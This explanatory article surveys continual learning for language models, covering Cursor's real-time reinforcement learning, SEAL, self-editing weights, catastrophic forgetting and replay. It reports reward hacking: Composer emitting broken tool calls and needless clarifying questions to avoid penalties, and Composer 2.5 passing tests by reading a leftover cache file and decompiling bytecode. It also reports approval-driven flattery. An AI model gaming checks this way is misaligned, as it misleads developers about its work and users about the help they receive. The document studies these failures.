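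Keeping the data on-policy also wastes computing capacity. In simulated training, Cursor generates attempts and updates weights at the same time, and swaps in new weights partway through an attempt. This keeps the chips in use but makes some of the data slightly out of date. In the real-time loop, the data are fully or almost fully on-policy, and Cassano said that chips sit idle for long periods as a result. Older data would make it even harder to learn from such a noisy reward and would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

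The method also cannot turn a bad model into a good one, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback. Dzhulgakov called the method the "cherry on top" of the earlier training.

### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer learned to exploit its reward in two ways, both of which resemble Tab's option of showing nothing. When success is unlikely, an action with zero reward is better than an attempt with a negative expected reward. This was deliberate in Tab, but it meant that Composer could score better by avoiding difficult work.

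One loophole involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating those examples as negative ones.

The other loophole was asking questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often it asked. The rate of edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

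Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will object. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition. That is true, but a reward can fail to capture what users want. Users of Composer saw its needless questions, yet the reward did not count them as failures. Users also can't object to faults they haven't noticed.

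Simulated training has similar problems. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such behavior. In the real-time loop, users may get a version with such a problem before anyone corrects it.

### Still a series of frozen checkpoints

Composer's weights do not change while a programmer is using it. A correction that someone makes in the morning, averaged with a huge number of other sessions, may contribute to a version that Cursor releases that afternoon. Cursor still trains each version, freezes it, tests the fixed copy and then releases it, but at a much faster pace than usual. Because training is a separate phase, this is not continuous weight updating in the strict sense.

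The delay before the learning signal arrives limits how fast the cycle can run. Users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. As agents take on longer jobs, users may return only after several hours, although they can then judge finished work. Cassano expects that Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the cycle again.

Research systems that learn from deployment often share a structure. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a model works on the user's side, a server extracts lessons from records of that work and trains the model on those lessons, and the new version goes back to the user. The system's designers expect a better model to produce more informative records for the next round.

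### A model that writes its own training data

A model can also take over part of the training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system in which a model writes the data it will learn from. They tested it mainly on SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions about each. The model had to answer the questions later without seeing the passage.

SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. The system trains an adapter on this list, and the altered model then answers questions about the passage. In the outer loop, the model writes five self-edits for each passage, and reinforcement learning trains it to write more like the most successful one. During this phase, the system discards the adapters and keeps the model's improved ability to write training data.

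The 7-billion-weight model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before any training, and only 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. Adding implications that the model had written without reinforcement learning raised the score to 39.7 percent, while adding implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, raised it to 46.3 percent. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model's own data gave 47.0 percent. How a fact is presented in training clearly matters, since a model can learn it from a dozen restatements after failing to learn it from the original sentence.

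Reinforcement learning helped less when the model had to learn from 200 passages together. SEAL scored 43.8 percent, against 41.0 percent without it, a gain of 2.8 points instead of 7. When the model learned passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

SEAL also did well on puzzles from ARC-AGI, where the self-edit specified how to alter the examples and what learning rate to use. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 percent of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent before. But this test used only eight puzzles, which the team had selected because the small model could solve them with the right settings.

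Using SEAL on everyday conversations would be difficult because it needs a test for everything it learns. Each passage in the experiments came with questions and reference answers, but a user's documents usually don't. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. Testing a self-edit is also slow, because the system has to train and run an altered model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of testing five self-edits for each of 50 passages would take four to six hours if the system tested them one at a time.

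*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In SEAL, the model chooses only the data and a few settings, and a fixed training procedure changes the weights.

### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues removed the training procedure in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights through a Python session and asked it to become better at competition mathematics. The session blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to write code that changed the weights directly.

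At the start of a session, the model received its own graded answers to 256 practice problems. It could then run code up to 200 times and request up to 20 forward passes. In this experiment, a forward pass was a batch of work, such as answering up to 128 problems or reading the model's internal activity on chosen texts. The most important tool was a paired test, in which the model answered the same problems with the original and edited weights, using the same random seeds.

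The model found that it was losing many answers because it ran out of tokens, while nearly every answer that it finished was correct. In some cases it had already reached the solution and then repeated a sentence until it hit the limit. In its sessions it therefore looked for differences between its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers. A typical edit had the form

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\,u u^{\top} W$$

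Here u is a direction of length 1 that separates the two kinds of activity, and W is a matrix that a layer uses to produce its output. With α = 0.05, the edit removes 5 percent of what W contributes along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

The main experiment had eight sessions. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 reserved problems that the session could not otherwise use, and the model then submitted or withdrew it. The model withdrew in five sessions, three because it had found no edit worth keeping and two after the reserved test showed almost no gain. The researchers then tested the three submitted edits on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem.

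| Weights | Accuracy | Answers that hit the token limit | Accuracy among the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| Session 1 edit | 57.8% | not given | – |
| Session 2 edit | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| Session 8 edit | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Nearly all of the 6.6-point gain in session 8 came from finishing more answers; the edited model was no more accurate when it did finish. This is still an improvement, since an unfinished answer is useless to users, but it is not evidence that the model became better at mathematical reasoning.

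The session 8 edit only added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers, which use the same kind of fast-weight memory as Gated DeltaNet. According to the model's explanation, this makes the memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

The reserved test predicted the final result rather unreliably. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 each gained 2.5 points on it, with a standard error of 1.2. On the unseen problems, one gained a statistically insignificant 0.5 points and the other gained 6.6. This may be partly because the reserved test allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final test allowed 16,384.

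Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the experiment did not test whether a model can build on its earlier edits. Three unrelated edits with different scores would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. The researchers mention running a session on an already edited model as future work.

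### Repairing a damaged copy

The same team also gave the model a damaged copy of itself. The team had replaced eight rows of one matrix with random numbers spread 200 times as widely as the original values, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. The undamaged model did the reasoning, but all the tests and weights it saw came from the copy. The instructions mentioned only that some values were corrupt.

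The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most 162 times in any other. The model then capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix and in 19 others that didn't need it. Accuracy on 200 unseen problems rose from zero to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0 percent. The repair also restored most of the copy's ability to answer questions about images, raising its score on six tests from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, although the session had used only text.

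This fault was fairly easy to find, because weaker noise of the same kind barely affected accuracy and only very large values broke the model. The repair also depended on an intact copy of the model to diagnose the fault. A deployed model that had damaged its own weights would have to use the damaged network instead.

Smaller models of the same family failed in ways that show how much the test matters. The 2-billion-weight model mostly wrote code that did not run, and it made no edits. The 4-billion-weight model made largely random changes. In each of its 17 paired tests, the edited version solved nothing while the original solved 40 to 50 percent, yet the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it could not detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that reduced its score from 47.5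 percent to zero. One full session per size on each task is too few to establish how ability depends on size, but testing only on problems already answered wrong would hide a loss of accuracy in a system of any size.

### Comparing the learning signals

SEAL and the self-editing model are less independent than their names suggest. The model proposes the change, but reference answers written by someone else determine whether it helped. Most real use comes without reference answers, so a system that learns from it has to choose among imperfect signals.

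| Signal | Delay | Noise | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | None, since the next token is already in the text | Low, but it measures predictability, not usefulness | Hard on other people's text, easier on the model's own |
| User reaction | Moments for a code suggestion, up to an hour for an agent's edit, longer for long jobs | High | Easy, through anything that pleases users or avoids blame |
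| Verifiable outcome | As long as the task and the check take | Low if the check covers the whole task | Harder, but capable models find gaps in the check |
| Self-assessment | Almost none | Errors tend to repeat, so averaging does not remove them | Very easy, because the judge changes with the model |

Prediction error is the most plentiful training signal, and test-time training depends on it. The signal's main weakness appears in SEAL's results, where training a model to predict the words of a passage hardly improved its answers to questions about that passage.

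*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared the other three over much longer periods than usual. Small models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights worked on 30 simulated tasks a day, and each night the system trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study included 127 such runs, some lasting a simulated year. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved at first and then got worse, a decline that a short trial would have missed.

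Kongsilp also built a separate judge that read the user's reaction and never changed during a run, so the working model could not alter how it was judged. The main difficulty was that people often thank an assistant for trying and then give up on it. One version of the judge counted such thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 those runs had declined to the level of self-judgement.

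Users' reactions can't reveal failures the users don't know about, even if the reactions are read perfectly. In simulated customer service, where customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request, 80 percent of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts went with a lower final score (rank correlation −0.81). The models were tiny and the users simulated, so the exact rates may not apply to ChatGPT, but real customers are often just as polite and badly informed. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users is an example of what can happen when training gives too much weight to approval.

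A user's words contain more information than a score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that calculates how the model would have replied if it had already seen the user's follow-up message, then trains the model towards that reply. This gives a correction for each token instead of one number for the whole answer. The model still has to infer how widely a correction applies. Someone who asks for a shorter email may not want shorter contracts, and other users may not want either. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) focuses on this problem and notes that some messages give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

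Verifiable outcomes are the best of the four where they exist. A program passes or fails its tests however appealing the model's reply sounds. But a single result at the end of a long task doesn't reliably show which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of one failed tool call among hundreds, which barely affects the final reward. Cursor now adds a short hint at the point of the mistake and trains the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

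A model can also pass the tests without doing the task as intended. In one kind of exercise, Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for writing it again so that the original tests passed. Composer 2.5 once extracted the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. The tests could not detect these shortcuts, and Cursor found them only with separate monitoring tools.

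## Learning new things without losing old ones

A good learning signal improves a model at the task it is practising, but the same weights also hold everything else the model can do. Gradient descent adjusts the weights only to lower the loss on the current batch, so it does nothing to protect those other abilities. If changing a weight helps with chemistry questions, the weight will change, even if the model also needs it for French grammar.

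The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on sums that add one, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums that add two. As the network learned the second set, it lost the first. They called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

A network can lose old items when it learns new ones because it spreads each item over many weights and uses each weight for many items. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* gives the example of a network that recognises spoken words. Once it has learned a large vocabulary, a quick adjustment to add one more word also overwrites other words that depend on the same connections. Overlapping keys in a delta-rule memory interfere in the same way.

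A network that forgets an old task when it learns a new one may still have enough room for both. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* describes a small simulated network that learned one task and then another. Its score on the first task fell to 0.52, no better than chance. When the researchers mixed training on the two tasks, the same network learned both. The order of training caused the forgetting, and a model that learns from its users can't choose that order.

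### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its thousand categories to make a long series of tasks, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. The tasks did not get harder, and they tested each network only on the current one, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower the score. The networks got up to 88 percent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

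A network can lose plasticity even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about the first 3 million time steps of training, then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt, and most of the units in its network had become inactive.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step. They conclude that gradient descent is not enough without such a random component. That conclusion looks too strong, because in their own experiments a network kept improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks with only a penalty that kept its weights small. They also used fairly small networks, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much.

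Designers have to balance forgetting against loss of plasticity. A network that changes easily learns quickly but also forgets quickly, and making it more resistant to change reduces both. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* calls this the plasticity–stability problem. A frozen model is the extreme case of resistance to change, so it keeps everything already stored in its weights but can't add anything new to them.

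### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

People forget too, but learning Spanish does not make someone forget how to drive. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an influential explanation in 1995, the theory of complementary learning systems.

According to this theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly. *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation* explains that the hippocampus uses distinct patterns of activity even for similar events, so storing one event barely disturbs another. The cortex uses overlapping patterns, which help it to generalise. Two dinners at the same restaurant would get separate patterns in the hippocampus, while the cortex would gradually learn what dinners there have in common. But overlap also exposes the cortex to catastrophic forgetting, so it has to learn in small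 steps, with new examples mixed in among old ones.

Replay supplies the mixture. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus repeats patterns of activity from waking experience at a faster speed, according to *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*. These replays often accompany sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast, rhythmic activity. Each replay lets the cortex learn a little more from an event without the animal having to live through it again.

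Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026), in *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, tested the effect of cutting ripples short. At the start of each trial, a rat tasted a flavour that indicated which of six arms of a maze held food. The rats took six to eight weeks to learn the six pairings. The experimenters then replaced three or all six of the flavours. The rats did little better than chance on the new flavours in the first session. After that one session and a period of rest and sleep, they did far better than chance.

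In four other rats, a device detected each ripple as it began and disrupted it with an electrical pulse. After two such rest periods, these rats still failed with the new flavours, although they remembered the old ones. In control experiments, the pulse came 200 milliseconds later and left the ripples intact, and the rats learned as quickly as usual. The failure was therefore caused by losing the ripples rather than by the pulse.

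The disruption only delayed learning. After an undisturbed night, the rats did well with the new flavours the next day. Bhattarai and Dragoi also think the important activity joined flavours and places in new combinations instead of repeating past experience. Disrupting ripples is also not quite the same as disrupting replay, since Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay can occur without ripples. The delay in learning agrees with an older experiment by Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009), in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*. They disrupted ripples for an hour after each day's training, and their rats learned the location of food more slowly than rats that received pulses between ripples. Ripples during waking may matter less. When Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024)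 disrupted them, in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, the rats remembered locations as well as before.

### Synapses that become harder to change

A synapse could also protect a memory by itself. In Stefano Fusi and colleagues' cascade model, each synapse is either weak or strong, but how easily it switches can vary. *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks*, which applies this idea to artificial networks, explains that repeatedly strengthening a strong synapse makes it more resistant to weakening but no stronger.

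The benefit shows up in how slowly memories fade. Suppose N synapses store a stream of unrelated memories, one per time step. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* compares the strength of one memory's trace, relative to the noise from the others, after t more memories. Leaving out some slowly varying factors, the traces are

$$\text{simple switch: } \sqrt{N}\,p\,e^{-pt} \qquad \text{cascade: } \frac{\sqrt{N}}{t} \qquad \text{Benna–Fusi: } \sqrt{\frac{N}{t}}$$

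where p is the probability that a simple synapse changes when a memory arrives. A memory becomes unreadable when its trace falls to about 1. With a million synapses and p = 0.1, that takes about 46 further memories for simple switches, about 1,000 for the cascade model and about a million for the third model.

The third model, from *Complex synapses as efficient memory systems* (Benna and Fusi, 2015), extends the idea behind the two-variable model of synaptic consolidation by giving each synapse several internal processes that run at different speeds. The results are mathematical and assume that memories are random and unrelated, which real ones are not. But they show that a synapse with a hidden record of its history can retain far more than one that stores only its present strength.

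### Replaying old data

The most direct way to counter forgetting in a language model is to mix old training data with the new. This recreates the conditions in which the small simulated network learned both its tasks, and it doesn't slow down the finished model.

The weakness of rehearsal is that the amount of data to replay keeps growing. If a system replayed every earlier day's data in full, the hundredth day of training would take a hundred times as long as the first. A developer can replay a sample instead, but then each old subject gets less practice. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that modern models go through many rounds of training, so a developer who wants to preserve both general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions has to rehearse data from several stages. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues,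 2026) points out that keeping the examples also takes storage and raises privacy problems. The privacy problems are especially serious for a model that learns from private conversations.

### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during new training. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

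$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance. The developer estimates it by taking the gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight, squaring it, and averaging over old examples.

For example, suppose two weights start at 0 and must add up to 2 for the new task. Ordinary gradient descent would raise each to 1. If F is 9 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the sum in the penalty is 9 + 1 = 10. Raising the first to only 0.2 and the second to 1.8 solves the new task just as well and cuts the sum to 3.6. The penalty therefore shifts most of the change to the weight that matters less for the old task. This is somewhat like a cascade synapse, which resists change once experience has confirmed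 it.

The formula treats each weight separately, although weights act in combination, and it measures importance only near the old values. As tasks accumulate, fewer weights remain free to change. *PLATE*, a method from 2026, instead finds redundant neurons in the trained network and changes only those, so a developer can use it without ever having had the original data.

### Writing to a few memory slots

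Lin and colleagues protect old knowledge by leaving nearly all the weights unchanged. They replace one feedforward layer with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. For each token, each of the layer's four heads reads the 32 slots whose keys best match the current activity, and the layer mixes their values. The slots' keys and values are weights, unlike those in an attention cache, so changes to them persist.

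Some slots help with grammar and other general matters, so changing every slot that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting. The method scores each slot with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

c(i) is how often the new batch reads slot i, |B| is a number of batches of ordinary text, in this case 1,000, and nᵢ is how many of those batches read the slot. A slot that all of them read has a score of zero, because log(1001/1001) = 0. The system then updates only the highest-scoring slots, such as the top 500.

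The team taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to models with 1.3 billion weights, then tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Training all the weights reduced the score by 89 percent, and training an adapter reduced it by 71 percent. Sparse memory finetuning reduced it by 11 percent and taught the new facts at least as well. Some facts required changing very few slots, such as 25 for the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*.

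Part of the difference could have come from the optimiser, since the sparse method used plain gradient descent and the others used a variant of Adam. Lin and colleagues found that the other methods forgot less with plain gradient descent, but also learned less. When every method used Adam, the sparse method still outperformed the others.

The bigger limitation is that the experiments covered only facts, which a model could also look up in a document. A skill, such as a better way of debugging code, is harder to store in a table, and the team leaves skills to future work. The test was also short, at a thousand facts, for a table that would have to serve for years. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes one practical obstacle by adding memory layers to models that other developers had already trained. It also found that the best way to choose slots depends on the task.

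### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers supplied by someone else, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generates itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model both ways on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For the same improvement on the new task, supervised fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on older tests, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

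Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the same probability after training. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new model has nearly stopped giving answers that the old one often gave.

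An invented question with two correct answers, A and B, shows how equally good models can differ:

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitating answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 60% | 85% | 1% |
| B (correct) | 10% | 14% | 98% |
| C (wrong) | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from original | 0 | 0.78 | 3.25 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning and the one trained by imitation are both right 99 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the answers the model already tended to produce, while imitation replaced them.

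To test the explanation, the team trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The team then chose training labels that solved the digit task with the smallest possible divergence, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting only because it keeps the new answers close to the old ones.

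The same experiment gives a reason to doubt weight penalties. A measure of weight change that accounted for each weight's importance, as elastic weight consolidation does, explained only 58 percent of the variation. Small changes sometimes did a lot of harm, even though some large ones did none.

KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in language models, where it explained 71 percent of the variation. The evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting is stronger. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect in models of up to 8 billion weights. In most of its tests, reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting without an explicit penalty on KL divergence as with one, so the penalty does not explain the advantage. The paper also showed that the data does not have to come from the latest version of the model. Answers from the original model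 alone were not enough, but generating new ones at the start of each pass through the training set greatly reduced forgetting. This matters for the cost of a system like Cursor's, which leaves chips idle to keep its data on-policy.

Reinforcement learning still needs a reward, and it can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes. A model that has never read about a recent earthquake is unlikely to name the affected regions by luck.

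### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation gets around this by using the model's ability to learn from context. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only a question and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model, or a running average of its recent versions, with an expert's answer to that question in its context. For each token the student wrote, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The model gradually learns to do unaided what it could previously do only with help in its context.

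The teacher is useful because it performs well and its answers stay close to the original model's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded 42 percent of the time alone and every time with an example answer in context. Measured by KL divergence, its answers with the example were about half as far from the original model's as those of a model fine-tuned on the examples.

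The team then taught one model three skills in succession: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model kept each skill while learning the next with self-distillation, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. The team also used self-distillation to teach a model facts about natural disasters in 2025. That model got every detail right on 89 percent of questions, compared with 80 percent after fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9 percent after training on the articles alone. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98 percent, compared with 80 percent after fine-tuning on questions and answers.

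These gains required about two and a half times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as much time, because the model has to write answers during training. A 3-billion-weight model learned less from the method than from fine-tuning because it wasn't good enough at using the examples. Student models also picked up odd habits, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Some forgetting remained, and the models learned only three skills, far fewer than a person learns in a working life.

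*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) provides evidence that on-policy data matters. On a coding task, its method balanced learning and forgetting better than standard reinforcement learning did. Training the student on the teacher's answers, instead of correcting the student's own, taught it less and made it forget more.

### Preparing a model to keep learning

Developers can also make later learning easier during pre-training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

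$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

With a learning rate γ of 0.001 and the usual weight decay λ of 0.1, each training step shrinks every weight by 0.01 percent. A team pre-trained models of up to 4 billion weights with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on new tasks. For models pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight, a λ of 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. For a model pre-trained on 140 tokens per weight, a λ of 0.1 gave better predictions at the end of pre-training, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

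This fits Dohare and colleagues' finding that small weights preserve plasticity. But Han and colleagues measured how well a model learns once, not whether it can still learn after thousands of updates. Their summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, leaves open whether the benefit extends to much larger models.

### Is forgetting still the main problem?

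Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers have spent too long on forgetting. They mostly studied small networks trained on long series of tasks, whereas large pre-trained models forget much less. In a wider network, the weight updates for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, so they interfere with each other less. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Some apparent forgetting is also shallow, because the earlier layers still hold the old information and retraining the output layer recovers it.

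Lampinen thinks the greater weakness of language models is now positive transfer, where learning one thing helps with others. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models can do something similar within a context, but there is no general method for carrying the benefit into later sessions. Like Behrouz and colleagues, Lampinen suggests that the sharp boundary between context and weights may be part of the problem.

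Forgetting may still be a serious problem. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a pre-trained model lost most of its score on general-knowledge questions after learning a thousand facts. That model was small, but the kind of data may matter as much as the size of the model. Developers prepare large, varied datasets for each stage of training and check the result. Continuous updating would mean thousands of small steps on whatever data users happened to provide, and small losses could add up. If an ability lost 1 percent of its strength at every update, only about 37 percent would remain after 100 updates, which would take about three weeks on Cursor's five-hour cycle. Even if retraining could recover an ability that the model no longer showed, users would be without it in the meantime, which would be particularly worrying if the ability was to refuse a dangerous request.

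Lampinen's argument is convincing for a few large, well-planned stages of training, but the evidence does not yet cover a model that never stops learning. Lampinen is probably right that retention alone is too low a standard. Bhattarai and Dragoi's rats needed about 16 sessions to learn their first set of flavours and about one for each later set. The experiments on sparse memory and self-distillation measured whether models kept old knowledge, but not whether they learned each new skill more easily than the last.

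## Which kinds of learning need weight changes

A developer worried about forgetting could leave the weights unchanged and have the model write notes, search them later and load the results into its context, as ChatGPT already does with a user's name. Whether that is enough depends on what the model has to learn.

### The dispute over learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that notes are not enough. Patel spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to clean up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. The models were fairly good at this (Patel gave them five out of ten), but they did not get better with practice the way human editors do. Within a session, a model made good suggestions after Patel rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

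Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. One student tries to play and makes a mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. However good the instructions become, no student will play well on the first attempt. The analogy is persuasive for skills that are hard to put into words. H.M. got better at tracing a star although he could not remember practising, so his improvement did not depend on anything he could have written down.

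The case for weight changes is less persuasive for editing text, because a language model already writes well and examples can show it a particular style. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why Patel couldn't start each session with a set of well-chosen examples, given that a few paragraphs were enough to help the model mid-session.

In a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's editing problems. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models could do the same, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, which Greenblatt regards as differences of degree.

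A long enough context could in principle hold everything a new employee learns. An employee who hears or reads 150 words a minute for 1,000 hours, or about six months of work, would take in nine million words, roughly 12 million tokens. At 320 KiB per token, the figure for a typical model with 70 billion weights, the key-value cache would need almost four terabytes, about 28 times as much as the weights. Retrieval needs far less memory because it loads only the relevant notes, but it works only if the search finds them.

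Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed make a more general argument for learning during use. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they hold that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. That is a good reason to keep learning, but the result could be stored outside the weights, since a note can also correct an outdated belief.

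Patel still holds the original view and repeated the saxophone argument in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* in August 2026, but the forecast has changed. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI research produces measurable results, which models can improve without first learning the way an employee does. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel adds that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

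### Eight methods under one protocol

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, compares methods that change text with methods that change weights. Most of its experiments use Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model goes through a series of stages, and at each stage a method can update the weights, the prompt or another store of information. The researchers then test the model on every stage, including those it has not yet reached.

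Let R with subscripts i and j be the accuracy on stage j after the update at stage i, where i = 0 is the original model. With K stages, the two summary measures are

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k} - R_{k,k}) \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k} - R_{0,k})$$

Backward transfer (BWT) measures how later learning changed the accuracy on earlier stages, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer (FWT) measures how much earlier learning helped with a stage before the model trained on it. Here is an invented example:

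| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| After task 1 | 60 | 35 | 42 |
| After task 2 | 50 | 70 | 46 |
| After task 3 | 45 | 64 | 75 |

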